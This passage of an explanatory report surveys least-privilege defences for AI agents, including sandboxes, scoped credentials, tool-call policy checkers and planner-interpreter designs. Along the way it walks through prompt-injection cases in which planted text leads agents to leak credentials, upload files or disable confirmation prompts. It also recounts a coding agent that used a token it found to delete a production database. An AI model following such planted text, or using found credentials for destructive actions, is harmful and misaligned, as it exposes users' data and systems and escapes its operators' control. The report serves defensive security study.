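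Developers can't assume that a model will use only the access a task needs, even when nobody is attacking it. *FORTIS* (2026) tested which tools models choose when several would do. The models tended to choose tools that required fewer arguments, even when they had the information that the narrower tool needed. For requests about several items, they often picked a tool with access to everything instead of using a narrow one repeatedly. *SkillScope* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and files that users add to agents. Of 16,743 user tasks constructed to exercise these skills, 7,033 (42%) triggered behavior that went beyond what the task needed. Most of this excess behavior came from the skills' own written instructions.

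Where the token is kept also matters. If it is in the model's context, a planted instruction can make the model send it to someone. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a mediator that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent never receives them in readable form. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a similar module for private keys, possibly with hardware protection. Both designs address theft more than misuse. A hijacked agent can't take the key, but during the session it can still request anything the mediator permits.

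### Why a shell needs a boundary underneath it

Each calendar tool does a narrow task, so a developer can specify in advance what it may do. A coding agent's main tool is a shell, which runs any command the user could type. For example, the agent can use it to run a project's tests, which are programs that may read files, start other programs and connect to servers. Rules about tool calls don't cover these actions, because the test programs perform them without making tool calls. Nor can any checker determine in general what a script will do.

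But all of those steps pass through the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kashyap and colleagues argue for putting the check in the kernel because the agent can't avoid it by rephrasing a command or using an unexpected tool. They cite an attack on the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which planted text led the agent to edit a settings file so that commands no longer needed confirmation. The agent then ran the attacker's command. That change to the settings would not have affected a limit in the kernel.

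A sandbox is a set of such limits around a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, which lets shell commands change files only in the project's folder. The commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. The proxy allows connections to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. These limits also apply to every program that a command starts.

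Anthropic considers it necessary to limit both network and file access. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could read private keys and send them out. If file access were unrestricted instead, the agent could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

None of this requires an operating system built on capabilities. A developer can get much the same effects from ordinary tools:

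| Effect in a capability system | Ordinary way to get it |
|---|---|
| The agent holds no capability for a resource | Network access is off by default |
| The agent holds a weakened capability | A folder is read-only, or writable without deletion |
| The capability expires, or its creator revokes it | A token lasts for one session |
| The agent uses a secret without holding it | The credential stays in a proxy outside the sandbox |

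Claude Code's web version does the last of these for git, which developers use to share code. Inside the sandbox, git holds only a stand-in credential. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the contents of the request, for example that the agent is writing only to the branch chosen for the session. It then attaches the real credential and passes the request to GitHub. A hijacked agent could still write bad code to that branch, but it couldn't steal the real credential and use it elsewhere.

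Fixed limits like these don't depend on what the user asked for, so they can't distinguish a download that the task needs from one that it doesn't. Kashyap and colleagues point out that kernel rules usually require a list of allowed actions in advance, which nobody can write for an open-ended task. Their system, Argus, instead compares system calls with the user's request. When it finds a violation, it stops only the offending process and lets the agent find another way. They tested Argus with four models on a benchmark of 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones. The defense success rate ranged from 61.1% to 100%, depending on the model, and the agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their task utility. A check in the kernel is hard to evade, but if it has to interpret the user's intentions, it can be wrong like any other classifier.

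### How Anthropic contains its own agents

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compared the isolation in three of the company's products and reported several failures. Anthropic's praise for its own designs deserves some caution, but its reports of failures are more credible because it had little to gain from inventing them.

The chat product claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files disappear after the session, and the code has no access to the user's computer. The code can therefore do little damage, but it also can't work on the user's files.

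Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. At first it asked for approval before every write, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, with less and less attention. Anthropic then added a sandbox, and permission prompts fell by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, but it is good evidence that most of the prompts had concerned things the agent could do inside a fixed boundary.

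Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic didn't expect its users to judge shell commands. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. The code can see only a settings folder and the workspace folder that the user selects. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion, so the agent can have less access to the files than the user has. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine gets a weaker token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's credentials.

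Anthropic later loosened this design. Originally the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no component outside could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, which it says weakened security only slightly. It also moved local tool servers outside, partly because some had to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine no longer confines those servers, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

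Another drawback of isolation was that the software many companies use to detect suspicious behavior on their computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

The widely used parts, such as the software that runs virtual machines and the filters on system calls, held up, but code that Anthropic had written around them failed. Outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed material from a project before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the most direct case, a developer could have set off a command hidden in a stranger's project settings just by opening the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads those settings.

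### Data that left by a permitted route

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. The employee ran it. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

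All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result shows little about how often other prompts would work, but the reason it worked is more general. Claude Code's model-based defenses judge actions by what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. Asking the employee to approve each step might not have helped either, since they already believed the request was genuine. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work: a network rule that blocks the outside server and a file rule that keeps the credentials out of reach. Those rules work regardless of who wrote the prompt or what the user believes. However, the file rule has to cover reading, and the sandbox's basic setting restricts only writing.

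Data got out of Cowork despite its network allowlist. The list included the address of Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

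Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a capability grant, which gives the agent every function it can reach through that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. When it allowed its own address so that Cowork could connect to the model, it also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. Similarly, a developer may allow a seemingly harmless code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, but such sites usually accept uploads too.

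The repair narrowed the entry. A new proxy inside the virtual machine passes requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. In Hardy's terms, the domain had been only a name, and the proxy now also requires the matching right. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

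### An agent that deleted a production database

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. On its own initiative, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

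To delete it, the agent needed a Railway token, which it found in an unrelated file, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, says PocketOS had created this token only to add and remove web domains. The heise online article *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as saying that nobody at the company knew the token could also delete production volumes.

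Railway's account supports the point about scope. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the token had access to the whole account, the maximum possible and "more access than the work required", and that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the customer had granted the agent a fully permissioned token. Crane agrees about what the token could do but disputes that the agent was given it. Information Age reported his reply to critics: "Didn't give it access, it found it."

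The credential allowed much more than its task required. The agent was working on the test system and didn't need production access, and the token was intended for web domains, which didn't require power over storage. The agent's project configuration included written safety rules, but these didn't limit what the token allowed. When asked for an explanation, the agent produced text that read like a confession. Live Science rightly cautions against taking this as evidence of understanding, and the token's scope better explains why the deletion was possible.

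A narrower token might not have been enough. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace or a project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment, such as staging or production. Abdelwahab describes these levels as limiting where a token works, but not what it can do there. Even if a token meant for changing production domains had been limited to production, it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway's OAuth option, however, offers more granular permissions.

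Giving the agent its own staging credential would not have solved the problem either, because the agent found another one. The argument that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued holds only if no other usable credential is within reach. A sandbox would have helped if it had kept the agent from reading the file with the token. A list of approved domains would have helped only if it had left out Railway's address, which an agent working on systems hosted at Railway might well have needed.

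Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes of Crane's contact with its chief executive, though some early reports described three months of bookings as lost. The company's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the agent called an older interface that deleted them immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to that interface too, so even an agent with a valid token and excessive permissions can no longer destroy a volume immediately.

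## Writing rules that release individual tool calls

An agent that has to send mail needs the right to send mail, however narrow a token the developer issues. Whether it may send a particular message to a particular person is a separate decision, which the developer can settle with rules that examine each tool call. Setting up such rules takes five steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, with its arguments.
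2. Sort the tools by effect, separating those that only look something up from those that change or send something.
3. Write a policy, or have a model generate one, using only input that an attacker can't influence.
4. Check each call against the policy with ordinary code before it runs.
5. Decide what the agent learns when the check refuses a call.

### Propose, decide, execute

In the propose, decide, execute protocol of Bhattarai and Vu, the model never writes a raw command for a sensitive tool. It proposes an action by choosing a type from a finite set and filling in its parameters. An authorization function σ then decides:

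σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

The context includes the user's identity, the session and any labels on the data involved. The function is fixed code with no language model in it. If the function returns "allow", a trusted adapter translates the proposal into a real tool call and executes it.

Bhattarai and Vu describe a research assistant with six actions: searching, reading a document, summarizing it, writing to memory, sending email, and declassifying data, which removes a confidentiality label. One rule blocks any email that contains confidential material unless the material has been declassified first. If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to propose emailing a private key to an attacker, the rule blocks the email regardless of what the PDF says, because the key is labeled confidential and has not been declassified.

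The guarantee is that no call σ denies will run, but an allowed call can still do harm. As Bhattarai and Vu put it, "A user authorized to send emails can still send harmful content." The guarantee also depends on what the developer tells the checker. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a partly verified checker for agents, lists what the application must get right: the effects of each tool, which sources count as trusted, and who can issue approvals. The checker can't enforce a rule that the policy lacks. Even a retrieval tool correctly listed as trusted may return text that an attacker wrote.

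### Sorting tools by effect

Shavit sorted the tools in the AgentDojo test environment for a study of such a check. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, read the descriptions of 69 tools and classified them by hand:

| Kind of tool | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Local read | 44 | Looks up the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel or bank data |
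| External read | 1 | Fetches a web page, whose address can carry data out |
| Write or outward action | 24 | Changes something or sends something |

The sorting lets a developer release local reads without checking them, on the theory that a planted instruction to read something does no harm until the agent writes or sends. *Ajar* (2026) defines a stricter standard, least-privilege precision, as how closely a check allows the calls a task needs and denies all others, whether or not those others could do damage. Releasing every local read fails this standard because it allows reads the task doesn't need. It is a reasonable compromise if the checks on writing and sending are sound, but one outward tool mislabeled as a local read would bypass those checks.

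Tools sometimes come with labels. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has four optional hints: whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints is treated as destructive and able to interact with the outside world. But the hints come from the server that offers the tool, and nothing ensures that they are accurate. The standard therefore requires programs to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so developers must classify most third-party tools themselves.

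One label per tool is too coarse for something like a shell. In *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026), the tool's author assigns each call an impact level based on its arguments: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. Whoever starts the task sets a ceiling, and the gate refuses any call above it. A scheduled monitoring job might run at 0 and a human operator's request at 1. In one of the paper's examples, a user at level 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file, and the gate refuses because deletion is level 2. Impact levels can't replace a rule about permission, because they can block an action the user requested.

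### Who writes the policy

A developer can write the policy by hand if the agent has one stable job. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. AWS says that once a developer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call the policy doesn't permit. The rules are written in a language called Cedar, and one AWS example lets a refund agent issue refunds below $500. A call goes through only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. The developer can first run the policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, to find false blocks before they interrupt anyone. A model can also draft the rules from plain English, and AWS validates the drafts before use.

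Rules for the office assistant are harder to write, because a rule that it may email only Dana is right for one request and wrong for the next. A model can write a new policy for each task, but it must write it before the agent reads any outside content, using only the user's request and a list of tools that the developer trusts. An instruction planted in Thursday's invitation then can't add a permission, because the policy has already been written.

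A generated policy can still be wrong. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models both omitted permissions that a task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. Making such a model stricter would reduce the excess permissions but increase the omissions. The policy can also be wrong because the request was manipulated. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes, such a request can include more than the user intended, for example if the user pastes in someone else's text.

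### An intent graph for the office assistant

Shavit has a model write the policy as an intent graph, a plan of permitted steps. The model receives the agent's system message, the user's request and the full tool catalog. Its instructions are to list only tools that the request plausibly needs, to restrict an argument only where the request itself determines the value, and to require an order only where one step depends on another or the user stated it. Formally, the graph is

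G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R)

- V is the set of steps.
- E contains the ordering rules. An edge from u to v means that v can't start until u is done.
- Λ gives the tools that each step allows.
- Π gives each step a test that a call's arguments must pass.
- R says whether a step may happen more than once. Shavit's default lets every step repeat.

Suppose the office assistant's user asks for a summary of Thursday's supplier event, mailed to dana@example.com. The graph would have two steps. "Read" allows the calendar tool. "Send" allows the mail tool if the only recipient is Dana's address, and it has to wait for "Read". When the assistant proposes a call, ordinary code goes through the following procedure without consulting a model:

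1. Collect the steps whose required predecessors are done. At the start, this is only "Read".
2. Keep the steps that allow the proposed tool. If none remain, block the call. A payment is "unknown", because no step allows the payment tool. An email before the assistant has read the event is "out of order".
3. Test the arguments. If no remaining step accepts them, flag the call as a scope violation. An email to an outside address fails here even after the assistant has read the event, because the recipient isn't Dana.
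4. Take the first remaining step and simulate completing it. If that would unlock a step with far-reaching administrative powers, block the call. Neither step in this graph has any.
5. Compare the call's text with the arguments of calls that failed an earlier check in the past 30 seconds. An email to Dana that contains the outside address from the refused email would match.
6. Mark the step as done, which may unlock others.
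7. Flag the call if its text matched a refused one. Otherwise allow it.

Blocked calls don't run, and flagged calls go for review. Simulating administrative powers never stopped a malicious call in Shavit's tests, so nearly all the protection comes from the plan and the argument tests.

In the calendar attack, the planted instructions first lead the assistant to search the mailbox. No step allows the search tool, so the audit blocks it. If the developer has released local reads, the search runs and the assistant gets the bank's message, but the audit still blocks the email to the outside address because of its recipient. Shavit reports a very similar case from AgentDojo's logs. A user asked who else was invited to a "Networking event" and wanted a summary. The event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent followed it. Shavit had the model generate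 three graphs for this task. All three contained only calendar and contact lookups, so each time the audit allowed the two legitimate calls and blocked the email.

The audit would still let the assistant mail the bank's message to Dana, because the recipient is correct and the request doesn't determine the exact text of the email. This gap is common, as 61.2% of the steps in Shavit's graphs placed no limits on arguments. The audit also can't detect when a different person is asking. When Shavit simulated another person taking over a session, the audit's verdicts detected it no better than chance, because the new person's requests produced graphs that permitted them.

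The argument tests are short expressions in a restricted form of Python. In early runs, this form couldn't handle lists properly, though many arguments are lists, such as the recipients of an email. The program silently discarded about a quarter of the generated tests. Under default-deny, a broken test must count as failed, because if it counts as passed, the check fails open unnoticed. Shavit extended the language until all 340 tests compiled and made the handling of broken tests configurable.

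### What each check stopped and what it cost

Shavit tested the audit on logged AgentDojo runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, using 21 tasks for development and the other 76 for the results below, which are averaged over three graphs per task. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeded in the log and the audit would not have flagged the first harmful call. Local reads do not count as harmful. The other two columns give the share of the 76 tasks, run without an attack, in which the audit blocked or flagged at least one call.

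| Checks in use | Attack success | Benign tasks blocked | Benign tasks blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool allowlist | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool allowlist, free local reads | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Allowlist and ordering | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Allowlist and argument limits | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Allowlist and argument limits, free local reads | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |
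| Everything | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Everything, free local reads | 2.0% | 23.2% | 31.6% |

The allowlist provides most of the protection, and its security is statistically indistinguishable from that of a tool filter already built into AgentDojo. Argument limits cut the remaining attacks by more than half, because they catch attacks that use a permitted tool with a different recipient. The ordering rules add too little protection to justify their false alarms. On the development tasks, they accounted for 26 of the 35 legitimate calls that the audit stopped or flagged, often because the agent did sensible work in a different order from the plan.

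Releasing local reads halved the number of tasks blocked under the allowlist and left the attack success rate unchanged. When Shavit also released the web-page tool in the full version, the attack success rate rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, so that tool, the only external read, needed its own category.

Shavit considers the allowlist with argument limits and free local reads the best combination, citing 4.3% attack success and 8.8% of benign tasks blocked. However, the attack figure is based on flagged calls not running, while the 8.8% excludes tasks in which calls were flagged but none were blocked. If flagged calls wait for review, 25.4% of benign tasks are interrupted. Shavit proposes a second model as the reviewer. In a test of this combination on one graph per task, the reviewer released none of the 226 flagged harmful calls but only 7 of the 28 flagged legitimate ones, so most of the interruptions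 remain. Bhattarai and Vu suggest that a usable system should have fewer than 5% false blocks. The allowlist with free local reads meets that threshold when counted by call, stopping 3.4% of legitimate calls, but no version of the audit meets it when counted by task.

The results also depend on which call is counted. If the first malicious call counts even when it is only a local read, free local reads raise attack success in the full version from 3.3% to 11.4%. Shavit introduced the measure used in the table after noticing this effect. That would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the measure is defensible here because an attacker who gets the agent to search a mailbox but not to send anything has gained little. The measure would be wrong for an agent whose answers other people can see.

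### Why the plan sets a floor on false blocks

An allowlist can't release a tool that the plan leaves out. Shavit's graphs contained 4.1 tools on average, from catalogs of 11 to 28. They covered 91.5% of the calls in the attack-free runs, but one missing tool is enough to block a task. The plan included every tool used in only 84.9% of runs, so the allowlist was bound to block a call in about 15% of tasks. The actual figure was 16.2%.

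Better argument tests or ordering rules can't lower the floor on the share of calls blocked, because they only add reasons to refuse. The developer has to improve the plans, let something extend them during the task, or exempt some tools. Allowing local reads even when they aren't in the plan is one such exemption. The blocked share could fall to 8.8% this way because many of the tools missing from the plans were harmless lookups, such as reading a chat channel.

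The floor counts tools that the agent used in the log, though, and the agent may not have needed all of them. When the audit blocks a call in a replay of an old run, the method counts the task as failed, but a live agent might have finished it with another tool. The replay therefore understates how useful the agent would remain. It also overstates security, because a live agent might find another way to carry out the attacker's instruction after the audit blocks a harmful call.

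Shavit tried to settle the question with live runs of a newer model, GPT-5.2. Without any defense, the model did not follow the planted instructions in any of the 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent and Shavit didn't run the defended versions. The table is therefore evidence about protecting an older agent, one more likely to follow planted instructions, from a fixed attack. Shavit didn't test attacks adapted to the audit.

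### Checking where an argument came from

Argument limits work only if the user's request contains the right value. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The agent has to get the recipient from a file, and planted text in another source may suggest a different account while the tool and amount stay the same. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) records where each argument may come from. A model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. The rules can require an exact value from the request or another trusted record, require a value from a particular field in a particular tool's output, or leave a harmless argument free.

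ToolFence keeps its state in a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold tokens and an action can happen only when the tokens it requires are present. One place holds the task's current stage, another holds permissions and their number of remaining uses, and a third holds tool results. Tool results can supply a value that a permission requires, but they can never create a permission.

If the user asks for one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay, the net contains one single-use permission for that recipient and amount. A proposal to pay Mallory instead doesn't match. The payment to BillPay reserves the single use before it runs, so the agent can't repeat it. If ToolFence can't determine whether the payment went through, the use stays reserved, which prevents a double payment but may leave the bill unpaid.

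ToolFence addresses incomplete plans by letting a separate model review a missing permission. If the reviewer approves, the system adds a narrow permission, and the agent must propose the call again. Li and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn while testing Llama 3.3 70B on attacks that used tool results and stored memories:

| Version | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack |
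|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without checks on arguments' values and origins | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% |

The agent completed fewer tasks with a fixed plan than with no defense. This agrees with Shavit's finding that omissions substantially reduce task completion, and here the agents ran live, so they could adapt to refusals.

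Attackers can also exploit the reviewer. In multi-step attacks, they spread instructions across several records so that a harmful action looked like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewer sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. These attacks still succeeded in 20.1% to 38.3% of cases, depending on the model. Checking where a value came from can also fail. In one banking task, the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord, and the checks allowed it because it came from the user's request.

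### Proving rules before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prepares one set of rules in advance instead of writing new ones for each task. A model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and attacks that got through earlier drafts. The rules use records with a limited set of possible values instead of raw text. These records cover things such as whether a tool sends data out, where an argument came from, and whether the user still has to approve something.

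Because the number of possible records is finite, a program called Z3 can search all of them for a hole. Given a safety statement A, it looks for a record r and a decision v such that

Policy(r, v) is true and A(r, v) is false.

Suppose safety statement A is that no data from an untrusted source may leave the company. If Z3 finds a solution, the policy can let such data out, and the model revises the rules. When Z3 finds no solution for any of the safety statements, administrators review the rules and freeze them. During a task, the system also limits the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs.

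This is a real proof, but it covers only the rules. While the agent works, a model still fills in some of the records, including where arguments came from. If it records an attacker's address as coming from the user, even a flawless policy will allow the email.

In tests of ActGov with four models, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The drop in task completion varied by model. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks without a defense and 60.0% with ActGov.

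Zhang and colleagues then tested the rules developed on each benchmark on the other. Still no attacks succeeded, but with the AgentDojo rules the same model now completed only 10.0% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks. With the AgentDyn rules, completion on AgentDojo fell to 22.4%, from 87.8% without a defense. Rules that deny whatever their writers didn't foresee prevent attacks on unfamiliar tasks mostly by blocking the actions needed to complete those tasks.

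### General rules and inferred attributes

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, avoid this problem with rules that mention no particular task. For each call, a model chooses answers to five questions from fixed lists:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Does the action risk irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
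- Do the arguments fit the request?

Nine fixed rules, applied in order, turn the answers into a verdict. The first six deny a call when the user wants no action, the goal can't be understood, the tool doesn't fit, the arguments don't fit, a risky request is ambiguous, or a risky call isn't essential. The next two allow any remaining call that is low-risk or is both clear and necessary. The last rule denies everything else. If the program can't read the model's answer, it substitutes answers that lead to denial.

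For the email to the outside address, the model might well answer that the tool fits, because the user asked the assistant to send mail. The fourth rule still denies the call if the model reports that the recipient doesn't match the request. The rules apply to each call separately, so they can't limit a dangerous sequence of calls unless one of the model's answers happens to reflect it.

With Qwen3-235B as the agent, attack success fell from 26.5% to zero across 7,545 cases, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 62.4% to 50.1%. Ma and colleagues also gave the attribute model (MiniMax-M2.7 in this test) 95 malicious calls, with text that disclosed the rules and told it which answers to choose. None of the calls passed. The text changed some answers, most often those about risk, but the answers about the tool and the arguments remained reliable.

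The fixed rules don't make the whole check predictable, however. When Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 queries 20 times unchanged, only 42% of the queries received the same verdict every time. Asking a model directly for "permit" or "deny" gave consistent verdicts for 32%, so the structure helps, but a developer still can't assume that a repeated query will get the same verdict.

The four designs divide the work between people, models and code differently:

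| Design | Who writes the rules | What a model does during the task | What the rules remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's audit | A model, for each task | Nothing, unless a second model reviews flagged calls | Completed steps and recently refused values |
| ToolFence | A model, for each task | Reviews missing permissions | Stage, remaining uses and tool results |
| ActGov | A model before deployment, with a solver and administrators checking | Fills in some records | Selected facts about earlier calls |
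| MetaPermit | Designers, once | Answers five questions about each call | Nothing |

ActGov's preparation makes most sense when a company's agent does the same few jobs every day. The office assistant's requests are too varied for that, so a per-task plan with controlled additions suits it better. This is particularly true for payments, because ToolFence tracks how many uses remain and can block a second transfer. MetaPermit would have to check that transfer against its rules as a new request.

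### What the agent learns from a refusal

A refused agent may look for another route to the same result, and an explanation can steer it toward a legitimate one. MetaPermit returns the reason for a denial, for instance that the recipient doesn't match the user's request. Ma and colleagues compared this with a plain "Tool call denied" and with no message, in 70 attack cases chosen because they involved refusals. The agent completed 60.0% of the user's tasks with a full explanation, 52.9% with the plain message and 50.0% with no message. Explanations also led to fewer repeated refusals. Two attacks succeeded when the agent got no message, and none succeeded with either kind of message.

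Guerin and Guerin take the opposite view. Their gate reports only a generic failure, so the model can't distinguish a blocked call from a broken tool. They argue that explaining refusals lets a hijacked model probe the policy until it finds a gap. This is plausible, but their experiments measured speed and task completion, not whether secrecy stops attacks. Ma and colleagues used fixed attack texts that didn't make use of the explanations.

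Whether an agent benefits from knowing how a gate works probably depends on the gate. If the gate compares the recipient with an address in the user's request, knowing this doesn't help the agent, because it can't change the request. But if the gate relies on a model's judgment, rewording the call may change the verdict, so the agent has a reason to try again after every refusal. Such a gate needs a limit on attempts, like the one in Claude Code.

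## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content

The checks in the previous section mostly apply to calls from a model that has already read the attacker's text. Other designs keep that text away from the model that chooses the actions. It chooses them from the user's request alone, before the agent reads Thursday's invitation, so the invitation's text cannot change the choice.

### Two models and an interpreter

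Simon Willison proposed the basic arrangement, known as the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. Google DeepMind built it into a system called CaMeL in 2025, and much of the later work extends or tests CaMeL. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that contains every tool call the task may need.
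2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the calls. It stores each result in a variable, and the planning model never receives the contents.
3. Where the task requires understanding a text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the arguments with a security policy.

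The interpreter is the release component here, and it runs nothing that the program doesn't contain. Suppose the office assistant's user asks it to send the company's order forecast to the contact person named in Thursday's supplier event. The planning model might write:

```
event = read_event("Thursday supplier event")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the contact's email address", event)
forecast = read_file("order forecast")
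send_mail(to=address, body=forecast)
```

In the first attack, the event description contains an instruction to forward the bank's latest message to an outside address. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may try to follow it, but it can only return text. The program has no line that searches the mailbox, so the bank's message isn't forwarded. At worst, the quarantined model returns something that isn't an address and the email fails. Untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan, a guarantee researchers call control-flow integrity.

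In the second attack, the description gives the attacker's address as the contact person's and contains no instruction. The quarantined model returns this address, which is a correct answer to the question it received, and the interpreter sends the forecast to the attacker. Every call was in the plan, but the user hadn't specified the recipient, so the plan had to leave it open, and the author of the invitation filled it in.

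### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's defense against the second attack is to attach labels to every value. Nikolaou and colleagues describe two kinds: "Sources" records where a value came from, and "Readers" records who may read it. When the interpreter computes a new value from old ones, it combines their labels too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the rule for a value z made from x and y as

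label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. For trust, this means that anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For readers, it means taking the people who appear on both lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

In the example, the address carries the label of the invitation it came from, while the forecast carries the list of people allowed to read it. Suppose that list includes the supplier's real contact. When the program reaches the last line, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is on the list. The attacker isn't, so the interpreter blocks the email. If the invitation had named the real contact, the email would have passed the same check and been sent.

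A rule about sources would be much less precise here. CaMeL has a policy that lets an agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. This is sensible because users normally choose their own passwords. The same rule for email recipients would block the legitimate request as well as the attacker's, since both addresses come from an invitation that an outsider wrote. The reader rule avoids this only if somebody keeps its lists up to date. Neither rule guarantees that the content is correct. Costa and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send.

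The labels are also reliable only if the interpreter tracks them correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues relay a criticism by Garby and others that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. For example, a program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an untrusted email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter skips the change, and "urgent" can keep its trusted label even though the email determined its value. Garby and others also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program, because whether a policy blocked the call depends on the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information flows. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

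### A graph that leaves reads free

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of tool calls instead of labels. A model draws up the graph before the task begins. An arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's result. If an argument isn't available yet, the model writes "unknown" and the type of value that belongs there. The agent then works through the graph in order and fills in the unknown arguments from earlier results.

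The agent may add calls that only read data, but not calls that change or send anything. If the invitation gave the contact's name without an address, the agent could look up the address in the address book, a step that a fixed plan might not have included. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, allowing added reads raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 51.6% to 69.1%. An and colleagues regard these reads as safe because they take no concrete action. That overstates the safety of tools that fetch web pages, which Shavit's audit had to treat separately.

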